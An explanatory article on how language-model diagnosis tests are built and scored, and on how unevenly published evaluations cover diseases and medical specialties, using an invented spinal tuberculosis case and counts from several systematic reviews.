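# Disease and specialty coverage in evaluations of language models on clinical diagnosis

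## What a diagnostic test of a language model measures

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to write replies to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Medical researchers have run hundreds of tests of how well these models diagnose patients. *Large language models for disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines diagnosis as identifying the disease that explains a patient's clinical data, such as symptoms, history and test results.

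In most of these tests, researchers collect descriptions of patients whose diagnoses they already know, ask a model to diagnose each one, and report the percentage it gets right as the model's accuracy. Accuracy depends on the model, the patients the researchers chose, and what they accepted as a right answer.

### From patient to score

A case is the account of one patient that the model receives. For example, a case might describe a 46-year-old man who has had pain in the middle of his back for four months. He sweats at night, has a slight fever and has lost eight kilograms. A scan shows damage to two neighbouring vertebrae and an abscess beside them. Cases can come from real medical records or published reports, or they can be invented, like this one.

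The man's doctors later found tuberculosis bacteria in a sample of the damaged bone and diagnosed tuberculosis of the spine. The case leaves out the sample because it would reveal the diagnosis. Ma, Ye and colleagues (2024) took the same precaution in *CLIBENCH*, a test built from the records of a Boston hospital. They removed the parts of each record containing information that became available only after the doctors had made their decisions.

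Tuberculosis of the spine is the reference diagnosis, the one that graders treat as correct. In the studies that *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed, reference diagnoses came from patient records or case reports, from answers that the case writers had set in advance, or from experienced specialists. Some sources are more reliable than others, and when the reference is wrong, a model's correct answer can be marked wrong. Bacteria in a bone sample leave little doubt about the diagnosis, whereas Ma and colleagues had to estimate the doctors' conclusions from the diagnosis codes on hospital bills.

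The researchers then send the model a prompt. Zhou and colleagues list its usual parts as an instruction, some context, the patient's data and a note on the form of the answer. Here it might read: "You are an experienced physician. List the five most likely diagnoses, most likely first," followed by the case. Small changes in wording can change a model's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which asking for the "primary diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" cut accuracy on cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, by 10.6%.

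Suppose the model replies with this list:

1. Bacterial infection of the vertebrae
2. Tuberculosis of the spine
3. Cancer that has spread to the spine
4. Multiple myeloma
5. Fungal infection of the vertebrae

A grader, either a doctor or another language model, compares the list with the reference diagnosis. Simple text matching is not enough because the same disease can have different names. "Pott disease", for example, is tuberculosis of the spine. The researchers repeat this process for every case in the test set, which is the full set of cases used to score the model in one study. If the model gets 62 of 100 cases right, its accuracy is 62%.

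### How the same answer earns different scores

The marking rule determines whether the man's case counts among the 62. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the model's first k answers. Tuberculosis is second on the list, so the case counts as correct for top-3 accuracy but not for top-1.

Over a whole test set, the difference between counting only a model's first suggestion and counting any suggestion in its list can be large. In *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (2025), Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, suggested diagnoses for 70 difficult cases. Its first suggestion was correct in 29 cases (41%), and the correct diagnosis was somewhere in its list in 49 (70%). Both figures fairly describe the same answers, so scores from different studies can't be compared without checking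 which rule each study used. The meta-analysis *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (2025) treats top-1, top-3 and top-5 diagnosis as separate outcomes.

So far the task has been open-list, meaning that the model has to name the diagnosis itself. In a closed-list task, the model picks from diagnoses that the researchers supply. Suppose the prompt offers four: a slipped disc, a fracture from brittle bones, ankylosing spondylitis (a chronic inflammation of the spine) and tuberculosis of the spine. The model's first choice, bacterial infection, is not on the list, but if it picks its second choice, which is correct, it scores full marks. If bacterial infection replaced the slipped disc, the same model would get the case wrong, even though its ranking of the diagnoses had not changed. A closed-list score therefore depends partly on how highly the model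 ranks the wrong options on the list.

In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 1,035 diagnostic cases with and without answer options. Average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. The gap was widest on 100 dermatology cases from public teaching material, where accuracy fell from 79.7% with options to 44.3% without. It was narrowest on questions from medical entrance exams, at 14.1 percentage points.

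Lucky guesses explain some of this. A model that could produce the right answer unaided in 57% of cases and guessed at random among four options in the rest would score about 68%. The other nine points or so must come from other help the options give, perhaps by including a disease the model would not have produced on its own, or by letting it rule out the alternatives.

Fang and colleagues tested mostly small models. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) included several large recent ones in *From Small to Large*, and the average score still fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they withheld the answer choices from 2,576 medical exam questions. All twelve models lost at least about 24 percentage points, though the larger model from each company kept more of its score than the smaller one. The average drop is a rough guide to what happens with patients, because not all of the questions concern diagnosis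 and some may be hard to answer as intended without their options.

### Kinds of breadth

A closed list also limits which diseases a test can assess a model on, and this is one of several ways a test can be narrow. Reports tend to conflate at least five kinds of breadth. Each of the invented test sets below is broad in one way and narrow in another.

| Broad in | Test set | Narrow in |
|---|---|---|
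| Number of cases | 500 cases of appendicitis | Diseases: there is only one |
| Specialties | 20 cases, one from each of 20 specialties | Number of cases: one patient stands for a whole specialty |
| Distinct diseases | 300 skin diseases, one case of each | Specialties: all the cases belong to dermatology |
| Care settings | 400 asthma cases from family practices, emergency departments, hospital wards and telephone lines | Diseases: there is only one |
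| Patient groups | 600 heart attacks in men and women of all adult ages from several countries | Care settings: all the patients were in hospital |

Another defect of the first test set is that a program could score 100% by answering "appendicitis" every time, without reading the case. Researchers who study one disease therefore also need patients who turned out not to have it. They usually report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears.

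Coverage in real tests is just as uneven. The largest earlier evaluation in a comparison by Ma and colleagues has 2,400 cases but covers only four abdominal conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis. It counts here as a single-disease study, in which researchers ask whether patients have one condition or which of a few named conditions they have. In a single-specialty study, all the cases come from one branch of medicine, such as ophthalmology. Ma and colleagues found that most earlier evaluations were one of these two types.

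*Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes* (2025) covers five areas of medicine with two exam questions each, so one mistake on a hormone disorder lowers a model's score in that area from 100% to 50%. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (2026) has 162 cases, but it reports the sizes of its largest specialty groups, which include neurology and paediatrics, only as 10 or more cases each. Scores from so few cases have wide confidence intervals, so a model's true accuracy could differ greatly from its score.

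Disease coverage is the share of the diseases or patients in a stated population that a test set represents. These two shares can differ widely. If a clinic sees 1,000 patients a month with 200 different diseases, and the 20 most common diseases account for 700 of those patients, a test set built from those 20 diseases covers 10% of the clinic's diseases and 70% of its patients.

### Specialties and diseases

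Counting the specialties in a test does not directly measure which diseases it covers, because a specialty is a way of organising doctors rather than a class of disease. Specialties are defined in several ways. Ophthalmologists treat one organ, the eye, and paediatricians treat one age group, children. Radiologists share a technique, reading images, which they apply to every part of the body. Emergency doctors treat urgent conditions of any kind.

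The man with back pain could see an emergency doctor, a radiologist, a spinal surgeon and an infectious disease physician in the same week, so his case could appear in a test of any of those four specialties. A set of 100 emergency cases and a set of 100 ophthalmology cases each count as one specialty, although the first may well include diseases of a dozen organs and the second covers only the eye. Lists of specialties also differ. Zhou and colleagues sort published studies into 19 clinical specialties, while the Boston hospital behind CliBench has 21 service departments, including both "surgical" and the narrower "cardiac surgery".

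Diseases have a more settled list. ICD-10-CM is the US version of the World Health Organization's international classification of diseases, and American hospitals and clinics use it to record diagnoses. Two federal agencies, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), publish the rules for using it. According to their *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), ICD-10-CM has 22 chapters "based on body system or condition". Each chapter splits into blocks of related diseases, then into categories with three-character labels, and finally into full codes of up to seven characters, often with subcategories in between. The table shows two diagnoses at each level. The diabetes example comes from Ma and colleagues.

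| Level | A patient with diabetes | The man with back pain |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases | Certain infectious and parasitic diseases |
| Block | Diabetes mellitus | Tuberculosis |
| Category | Diabetes due to an underlying condition | Tuberculosis of other organs (A18) |
| Subcategory | The same, with hyperosmolarity (overconcentrated blood) | Tuberculosis of bones and joints (A18.0) |
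| Full code | The same, with coma | Tuberculosis of the spine (A18.01) |

How broad a test appears depends on the level at which researchers count. Ma and colleagues worked with 283 blocks. ICD-10-CM has more than 70,000 full codes, far more than there are diseases, partly because one condition can have several codes and some codes are for other things. HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM*, a medical-coding vendor's list of this year's additions, has three codes for poisoning with certain solvents during an assault, one for the first course of treatment, one for later visits and one for lasting after-effects. Other chapters cover symptoms, causes of accidents and reasons for a check-up.

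The ICD-10-CM level used for marking also affects which answers count as correct. The model's first answer for the man, bacterial infection of the vertebrae, was a sensible guess, and a doctor might call it a near miss. But ICD-10-CM places that condition in the musculoskeletal chapter, so the answer is wrong even at the broadest level. Tuberculosis of the membranes around the brain would have been a strange answer for a man with a damaged spine, but it would have counted as correct at the chapter and block levels.

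A classification gives researchers a definite list to draw from. The sampling frame is the list of patients, visits or diseases from which they take their cases, and a stratum is a group within it from which they take a set number. For CliBench, the frame was the Boston hospital's admissions between 2008 and 2019. Ma and colleagues treated each ICD-10-CM chapter as a stratum and sampled evenly across them, so that common kinds of disease would not dominate the test. They then added cases from departments and wards that had too few. This gave the test a broad range of diseases, but it still excluded patients outside the frame, such as those a family doctor treated and sent home.

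### Which patients an accuracy applies to

A model's overall score depends on the case mix, which is the proportion of each disease, level of severity and patient group in a test set or clinic. No clinic sees equal numbers of every disease, so a score from an evenly sampled test set can differ from the model's accuracy in a clinic. Suppose a model recognises 90% of migraines and 50% of cases of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can also cause headache and can lead to blindness. It would score 70% on a test set with equal numbers of both, and 88% in a clinic with 95 migraines for every five cases of arteritis, although its accuracy on each disease is the same. The 88% is correct for that clinic's patients as a whole, but it greatly overstates the model's accuracy for the few with arteritis, half of whom it would miss.

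Doctors knew of this problem with blood tests and scans long before language models existed. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, states that sensitivity and specificity "are not fixed test properties" (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). Errors vary with the setting, how patients present and which tests they have already had. When the model received his case, the man with back pain had been ill for four months and had already had a scan. A family doctor might have seen him in the second week, when a sore back was the only evidence and the same disease would have been much harder to diagnose.

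The checklist therefore requires researchers to state where, when and on what basis they found their patients, and which other diagnoses the patients without the disease being tested for had. Reviewers using QUADAS-3, a tool that the University of Bristol dates to February 2026, first describe the ideal study for their question, then judge how far each real study's accuracy figures are biased or fail to apply to that question. Readers of an accuracy figure for a language model likewise need to work out which patients it applies to, given the diseases they had, where they sought care, how much their doctors already knew and who they were.

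## Counting what published studies cover

Ma and colleagues found that most tests before CliBench covered a single disease or specialty, and they argue that the few broader ones had too few cases to include many diseases. Readers can check such claims with an audit of the published studies, which is a table with one row per study and columns for specialty, diseases, number of cases and the kind of answer the model had to give. A study that came out as a preprint and later in a journal gets only one row. Deciding which studies to include and how to label them takes longer than the counting, and both decisions affect the result.

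### Narrow studies and small ones

Ma and colleagues' own table supports both claims. It lists 50 different studies, of which 35 (70%) are narrow: 3 concern particular diseases and 32 concern one specialty. The other 15 concern several specialties. Of those, 12 have 100 cases or fewer and none has more than 500.

They also argue that narrow studies often simplify the task by asking a yes-or-no question or supplying a list of diagnoses, but their table supports this claim less well. According to the table's labels, only four of the 35 narrow studies did this, and in the other 31 the model answered in free text.

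The table is a poor guide to study size because it sorts most studies into two bands, up to 100 cases and up to 500. The second band includes a study of ear, nose and throat disorders with seven cases. A larger review gives exact numbers. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, looked for studies from June 2018 to June 2024 that measured how accurately generative AI models diagnose patients. They kept 83 studies out of 18,371 records, mostly tests of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and found an average accuracy of 52.1%. The table below adds up their list of each study's specialty and number of cases. Two studies each used two sets of cases, which the table combines.

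| Specialty | Studies | Total cases | Median cases per study | Studies with more than 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 27 | 3,025 | 63 | 7 |
| Radiology | 16 | 2,759 | 119.5 | 10 |
| Ophthalmology | 11 | 797 | 22 | 2 |
| Emergency medicine | 8 | 879 | 58.5 | 1 |
| Neurology | 4 | 99 | 24.5 | 0 |
| Dermatology | 4 | 207 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Eleven other specialties | 13 | 836 | 30 | 2 |
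| All | 83 | 8,602 | 60 | 22 |

Of the 83 studies, 27 have 30 cases or fewer, half have 60 or fewer, and 61 have 100 or fewer. Only one, a radiology study with 751 cases, has more than 500.

Most of these studies are narrow only if radiology and emergency medicine count as narrow fields. Fifty-six studies (67%) fall outside general medicine, close to Ma and colleagues' 70%. But 24 of them are in radiology or emergency medicine, where tests can span many organs. Excluding those leaves 32 studies, or 39% of the total.

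The true share of narrow studies is probably between 39% and 67%, because at least five of the 24 radiology and emergency studies are narrow too. According to the study descriptions in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, one radiology study covers only brain tumours, another only muscle and bone disorders, and a third only chest cases. Ma and colleagues label a fourth study as disease-specific. The fifth, by Hager and colleagues, covers four abdominal conditions, and Takita and colleagues file it under emergency medicine. Counting these five brings the number of narrow studies to 37 of 83, or 45%.

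The same doubt applies to Ma and colleagues' table. About 13 of its 32 single-specialty studies appear under radiology or emergency medicine in Takita and colleagues' list. If those 13 are not counted as narrow, the narrow share falls from 70% to 44%. The two lists agree, but this is weak confirmation because about 46 of Ma and colleagues' 50 studies are also among Takita and colleagues' 83. Most studies therefore cover one disease or one specialty if radiology and emergency medicine count as single specialties, but the lists do not show whether most studies include only a narrow range of diseases.

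The claim that broad tests are small is better supported. Only seven of the 27 general medicine studies have more than 100 cases, and the largest has 488. These seven make up 8% of the 83 studies. Even if every radiology and emergency study with more than 100 cases counted as broad, the share would rise only to 22%.

Published studies provide very little data on most single specialties. The four neurology studies include 99 cases in total. Gastroenterology, endocrinology, gynaecology, paediatrics, orthopaedic surgery and plastic surgery have one study each, and those six studies include 145 cases in total.

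The recount is only as accurate as the case counts listed by Takita and colleagues. They give 80 cases for the study by Hager and colleagues, for example, while Ma and colleagues give 2,400. With the higher figure, two studies would have more than 500 cases instead of one, but the median would still be 60. The 30 studies in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* are similar in size, with a median of 57.5 cases, though at least 12 of them are also in Takita and colleagues' list. Two of the 30 account for 42% of all the cases. One has 1,226 eye patients. In the other, which has 758 emergency patients, the model judged how urgently each person needed care and did not have to name a disease. A review's total case count can therefore mislead readers about what its typical study contains.

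### What the bias ratings add

Takita and colleagues also rated each study with PROBAST, a checklist for judging studies of tools that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. They rated 63 of the 83 studies (76%) at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the study could have distorted the measured accuracy. The main reasons were small test sets and uncertainty about whether the models' training data included the test cases.

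In practice, the bias rating depends mostly on the number of cases. All 57 studies with fewer than 100 cases were rated high-risk, and 20 of the 26 with 100 or more were rated low-risk. For four of the other six, Takita and colleagues could not tell whether the model had already seen the cases. Accuracy did not differ significantly between high-risk and low-risk studies.

Large enough test sets are concentrated in radiology. Ten of the 20 low-risk studies are in radiology and five are in general medicine. Of the 32 studies from specialties other than radiology and emergency medicine, only three are at low risk, one each in rheumatology, urology and ophthalmology.

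PROBAST does not measure disease coverage. Takita and colleagues had high concerns about applicability for only 18 studies, ten of them in radiology. The urology study, with 306 cases from one specialty, did well on both ratings. This is reasonable, because Takita and colleagues asked about diagnosis in any field of medicine, which includes urology. A reader who wants to know whether a model can diagnose patients in a family practice would have to judge the same study differently. Someone auditing coverage should therefore record the diseases separately rather than rely on a quality rating to reveal narrow studies.

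### One study, several labels

Reviewers often disagree about what a study covers. Ma and colleagues classify a study by Tenner and colleagues as specialty-specific, while Takita and colleagues classify it as general medicine. The table shows other cases.

| Study | One label | Another label |
|---|---|---|
| Tenner and colleagues, 40 cases | One specialty (Ma and colleagues) | General medicine (Takita and colleagues) |
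| Mori and colleagues, 151 cases | One disease (Ma and colleagues) | Radiology (Takita and colleagues) |
| Nakaura and colleagues, 28 cases | Internal medicine (*Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*) | Radiology (Takita and colleagues) |
| Horiuchi and colleagues, 2024 | Neurology (Ma and colleagues) | Radiology (Takita and colleagues) |

Most of these labels are defensible. Brain scans belong to neurology by disease and to radiology by technique, and a study of one disease also belongs to a specialty. Putting all of this information in a single column causes problems, which an auditor can avoid by using separate columns for the diseases, the kind of doctor who would normally make the diagnosis, and the place of care. If a study lists its reference diagnoses, assigning each to an ICD-10-CM chapter measures breadth better than any specialty label.

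Relabelling one study hardly changes the overall mix of specialties in a list of 83, but it can matter a great deal for a specialty with few studies. Takita and colleagues list only one endocrinology study, so relabelling it would remove the specialty from their list.

### Why the rankings differ

Which specialties rank highest depends heavily on which studies the reviewers include. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* includes only studies that compared a model with clinicians. Ophthalmology ranks first, with nine of the 30 studies, followed by internal medicine with six, and general medicine and emergency medicine with three each.

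Doctors took part in 17 of the 83 studies that Takita and colleagues list. Counting only those 17 gives a very different mix of specialties from counting all 83.

| Specialty | All 83 studies | The 17 that compared models with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 27 (33%) | 1 (6%) |
| Radiology | 16 (19%) | 6 (35%) |
| Ophthalmology | 11 (13%) | 4 (24%) |
| Emergency medicine | 8 (10%) | 4 (24%) |
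| Others | 21 (25%) | 2 (12%) |

If only studies that compare models with doctors are counted, general medicine falls from first place to near the bottom and ophthalmology's share almost doubles. Radiology would also move to the top, yet it is not among the leading fields in the 30-study review. This is at least partly due to labelling. The clinicians in eight of the 30 studies included radiologists, but the reviewers describe several of these studies by disease or body part, such as brain tumours or thoracic cases.

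The specialties covered also depend on the type of model studied. Zhou and colleagues found studies in all 19 of their specialties, with pulmonology and neurology especially prominent, while Takita and colleagues have no pulmonology category. Zhou and colleagues included models that researchers had trained further on medical data, along with models that take in scans, sound, video or heart tracings. Studies of such models often use chest X-rays, and researchers have used recordings of speech and movement to detect dementia and autism. This probably helps explain why pulmonology and neurology are so prominent.

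In *Large Language Models in Medical Diagnostics*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2025) also defined diagnosis broadly, including studies of images and medical exam questions. Radiology was the most common field, with 16 of their 95 studies, followed by general medicine with 14 and neurology and ophthalmology with 10 each. They found 23 registered clinical trials of language models, none of which had reported results by March 2025. Oncology was the most common field among the trials, with six, but is not among the ten fields they name in their count of published studies. Researchers may therefore be planning to test models on patients in different fields from those where they have tested them on written cases.

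*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 studies that reported numerical results for any health care use, not only diagnosis. Internal medicine accounts for 57 (23.1%), surgery for 40 and radiology for 35. A language model, GPT-5 mini, sorted the studies into 19 specialties and could give one study several labels. Neurology was not one of the 19, so the review does not show how often researchers studied it. Matsuoka and colleagues tested the labels for consistency automatically but did not check them against human judgement, and they acknowledge that some may be wrong.

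In a 2025 *JAMA* review, Bedi and colleagues examined 519 studies. The largest group, just over a quarter, covered health care in general, followed by internal medicine, surgery and ophthalmology, Inside Precision Medicine reported. Many studies tested medical knowledge, for instance with licensing exam questions, and only one in 20 used real patient data. A study counted under internal medicine may therefore have used exam questions and no patient data.

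The ranking of specialties changes again when reviews use narrower inclusion criteria. *Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care* (2025) mostly covers chatbots that answer medical questions. The most common specialties among its 89 studies are ophthalmology with ten, gastroenterology with nine, and ear, nose and throat medicine with eight. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (2024) includes only studies in which people judged the models' output. Its most common specialties are radiology with 12 studies, urology with nine, and general surgery with eight.

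| Review | Studies included | Most common fields |
|---|---|---|
| Takita and colleagues | 83 that measured diagnostic accuracy | General medicine, radiology, ophthalmology |
| *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* | 30 that compared models with clinicians | Ophthalmology, internal medicine |
| Su and colleagues | 95 on diagnosis, including image and exam tasks | Radiology, general medicine, then neurology and ophthalmology |
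| Matsuoka and colleagues | 247 on any health care use with a numerical result | Internal medicine, surgery, radiology |
| *Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care* | 89 on patient care | Ophthalmology, gastroenterology, ear, nose and throat |

Radiology and ophthalmology rank high under most of these inclusion rules, so their prominence is probably real. The exact order of specialties is not very informative. A statement such as "ophthalmology is the most studied specialty" should be reported with the inclusion rule used.

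### Specialties that hardly appear

Nine specialties have a single study each in Takita and colleagues' list: the six small ones above, plus cardiology, urology and rheumatology. The list has no category for several large branches of medicine, including oncology, pulmonology, nephrology, infectious diseases, haematology and geriatrics. The case of the man with spinal tuberculosis would have to go under another heading, such as general medicine or radiology.

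A general medicine test set may well include pneumonia, kidney failure and leukaemia even if the list has no category for them. But readers cannot tell from the list how accurate a model is on those diseases, and with a median of 63 cases per study, few general medicine studies can include many patients with any one disease.

Family practice is easy to overlook because "general medicine" sounds like the same thing. Matsuoka and colleagues count general practice separately and found only three studies of it out of 247. They also found three on rehabilitation and four on laboratory medicine. Some of the general medicine studies in Takita and colleagues' list use published case reports, which describe patients very different from those a family doctor usually sees.

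Bedi and colleagues found that nuclear medicine, physical medicine and medical genetics each accounted for less than 1% of their 519 studies. For diagnosis, the gap in medical genetics matters more than the one in physical medicine, because identifying a disease is a central part of medical genetics, while physical medicine doctors often treat patients who already have a diagnosis, for instance after a stroke. For the same reason, it would not make sense to aim for an equal number of studies in every specialty.

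### Reviews from 2026

The literature has grown so fast that any count soon covers only a small part of it. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) counted 52 records in PubMed, an index of medical papers, for the first quarter of 2023 and 2,346 for the second quarter of 2026. Not all of these are diagnostic tests, and some are reviews or commentaries, but the 2026 figure is still 28 times the number of studies in Takita and colleagues' review. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help find 4,609 studies published in journals by September 2025.

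The number of radiology studies has grown along with the number in other specialties. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026) covers 246 radiology studies. Of these, 109 tested models on radiology cases, which is more than the total number of studies Takita and colleagues found across all specialties up to June 2024.

*Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks* (2026) reviews 16 studies from 2024 and 2025 on diseases of the mouth and jaw, a field with no category in Takita and colleagues' review. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on rare diseases up to February 2026. Rare diseases occur in every specialty, so their review cuts across the usual categories. Both reviews show that the literature now covers more diseases, but they can't show whether the typical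 study has become broader, because each review was limited to one subject.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies in which a language model grades the output of other models. Of these, 22 (45%) covered several specialties or general medicine, compared with 33% in general medicine in Takita and colleagues' list. Only six of the 49 concern diagnostic support, so the higher share may not indicate broader coverage in evaluations of diagnosis. The review lists emergency medicine, paediatrics and surgery as gaps.

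Recently published reviews can rely on older evidence. Matsuoka and colleagues published in August 2026 but searched the literature in January 2025. Nearly three quarters of the 761 articles from which they extracted data date from 2024, so their ranking mostly describes that year. *Mapping the generative era* (Peng, Tuo and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,226 papers up to the end of 2025, but its search was restricted to 12 subject categories, which included surgery, oncology and radiology but not ophthalmology, neurology or dermatology. Its data therefore can't show whether ophthalmology has kept its place. Bin Tareaf and colleagues have the most recent records, up to June 2026, but they sort them by task, such as diagnostic reasoning or answering questions, rather than by specialty.

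These reviews give no good reason to think that the pattern has reversed, but they don't show how the share of single-disease and single-specialty studies has changed since mid-2024. To estimate the change, an auditor could list every diagnostic study from the past year, draw 200 at random and record the diseases and number of cases in each. If half of the 200 covered a single disease or specialty, the true share would probably lie between 43% and 57%. That estimate would be precise enough to detect a large change from the 70% in Ma and colleagues' table, provided the auditor applied the same definitions to both.

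## Why studies choose one disease or one specialty

To test a model's diagnoses, a research team needs patients with known diagnoses, permission to use their details, and doctors who can judge the answers. A hospital department has all three for the diseases it treats, and often for no others. In their papers, researchers attribute narrow studies partly to a shortage of experienced doctors, the work of preparing records, and restrictions on data. Journals and regulators may also influence the choice, but this is mostly an inference.

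Ophthalmology, neurology and dermatology illustrate these constraints. Ophthalmology supplies most of the evidence because it has the most studies of the three.

### Finding cases

At least three tests of language models on eye disease in 2025 took their cases from EyeRounds, a free University of Iowa website that publishes descriptions and photographs of eye patients for teaching. Jiao, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Performance of Publicly Available Large Language Models in Corneal Diseases*, used 20 of its cases of disease in the cornea, the clear front of the eye. *Comparative Evaluation of Diagnostic and Management Capabilities of Infiniti AI and ChatGPT-4o* also used 20 of its corneal cases. Khan and Baker (2025), in *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT in Corneal Disease Recognition From Slit-Lamp Photographs*, showed ChatGPT-4o 22 images from the site's atlas without any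 patient information.

Teaching cases are already public and come with a diagnosis, so researchers who use them don't have to search hospital records. But a teaching collection often covers only one specialty, which limits any test set drawn from it to that specialty.

These teams appear to have chosen EyeRounds for convenience, an inference that a review of the field supports. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (2025) covers 187 studies of eye-related tasks, including diagnosis, exam questions and advice to patients. It reports that the most studied areas have broadly applicable tasks, easily available test data and common diseases, and that neglected areas often lack public datasets and have fewer specialists.

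Studies that share a source are also less independent. The three EyeRounds tests used 62 cases and images in total, but some of these may come from the same patients.

A team can also reuse its method within its own specialty. Delsoz and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 11 published glaucoma cases in 2023, then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 20 published corneal cases in 2024. Some of the same researchers also tested ChatGPT on case reports from neuro-ophthalmology, which deals with visual problems that arise in the nerves and brain. At least six people who worked on the 2024 corneal study also worked on the study by Jiao and colleagues. A team that moves from glaucoma to the cornea needs new cases and perhaps a few new colleagues, but studying heart disease would require a mostly new team.

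Researchers who lack suitable cases can write their own, probably about diseases they know. Lyons and colleagues wrote 44 descriptions of common eye complaints. *Exploring Diagnostic Precision and Triage Proficiency* (Zandi, Fahey and colleagues, 2024) used 80 simulated descriptions. The table compares five of these ophthalmology tests. The models tested are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

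| Study | Cases | Model's accuracy | Doctors' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delsoz and colleagues, 2023 | 11 published glaucoma cases | GPT-3.5: 73% | Ophthalmology residents diagnosed the same cases |
| Lyons and colleagues, 2023 | 44 invented cases | Top-3: GPT-4 93%, Bing Chat 77% | Ophthalmology trainees diagnosed the same cases: 95% |
| Zandi and colleagues, 2024 | 80 invented complaints | GPT-4 and Bard combined: 49% | Three ophthalmologists graded the answers |
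| Jiao and colleagues, 2025 | 20 corneal teaching cases | GPT-4o: 80% | Cornea specialists diagnosed the same cases: 92.5% |
| Khan and Baker, 2025 | 22 corneal images | ChatGPT-4o: 50% | Two consultants diagnosed the same images: 64% and 55% |

The figures for Lyons and colleagues come from *Opportunities and Challenges of Chatbots in Ophthalmology*. They are top-3 scores, which count a correct diagnosis anywhere in the model's first three, whereas Zandi and colleagues counted only the leading diagnosis.

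Test sets drawn from patient records can be equally narrow, because departments keep records of the patients they treat. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* lists a 2023 dermatology study by Stoneham and colleagues, who compared GPT-4 with one dermatologist on 36 cases from patient records. In a 2024 study of brain tumours, which fall under neurology, Mitsuyama and colleagues compared GPT-4 with radiologists on 150 cases from patient records.

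Dermatology is also hard to test with text alone, because someone has to describe the rash to the model, and a dermatologist's description may already contain much of the diagnosis. Newer models can examine images directly. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, summarises a 2026 study by Saab and colleagues in which actors played patients and supplied skin images, heart tracings and clinical documents over text chat. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the right diagnosis among its first three in 80% of consultations, compared with 68% for 19 primary care doctors. The study covered more than dermatology, but it still favoured diseases that show up in those three kinds of material.

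A single hospital can supply a wide enough range of cases for a broad study, as CliBench shows. A team with access to such a range may still choose only a few diseases because each one takes further work, much of it by doctors.

### Finding doctors

*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* compared models with 22 gastroenterologists on 67 difficult cases with digestive symptoms. According to the paper, the comparison went no further because experienced physicians are scarce and difficult cases take a long time to diagnose.

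The researchers also tested several models on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* whose main symptoms were outside the digestive system, and accuracy was similar or higher. Giving the models cases from other specialties was apparently much easier than finding more specialists for comparison.

A study that covers one specialty can recruit fewer doctors. Suppose a team wants two specialists to grade each answer and three more to diagnose the same cases. It needs five dermatologists for 100 skin cases, but 50 doctors for ten cases from each of ten specialties. The total amount of reading is the same, but each of the 50 doctors does only a tenth as much as each dermatologist would.

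The team could instead ask five general physicians to diagnose all 100 cases. That would be a reasonable comparison for a model meant to help general physicians, but it would not show whether the model matches a dermatologist on skin disease or a cardiologist on heart disease.

The difficulty of recruiting specialists may help explain why only one of the 17 studies with doctors in Takita and colleagues' list is in general medicine. It also affects studies within one specialty, which may compare the model with only one or two people. Stoneham and colleagues had one dermatologist, and the Infiniti AI study had one cornea specialist, whose answers also served as the reference standard. Khan and Baker's two consultants identified 14 and 12 of the 22 images, while ChatGPT-4o identified 11. These scores are close enough that a different pair of consultants could easily have changed the comparison.

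Free-text answers increase the need for specialists. Of the 30 studies in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, 19 used free-text tasks. If the reference diagnosis is herpes simplex keratitis, a viral infection of the cornea, a grader has to decide whether "viral keratitis" is close enough. A cornea specialist can judge whether the difference matters for treatment, but may be less sure about a nearly correct diagnosis in kidney disease.

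Language models now do some of this grading, which weakens one reason for staying within a specialty. Researchers still need doctors to check the grading, and other doctors if they want to compare the model with human performance.

### Privacy rules

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, used MIMIC-IV, a database of almost 300,000 patients at a Boston hospital. Privacy concerns and the data usage agreement prevented them from sending its records to companies such as OpenAI and Google. They could not test ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Google's Med-PaLM for this reason, so they used openly available models based on Meta's Llama 2.

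This rule narrowed their choice of models, but not of diseases. CliBench draws on records from the same hospital and covers far more conditions.

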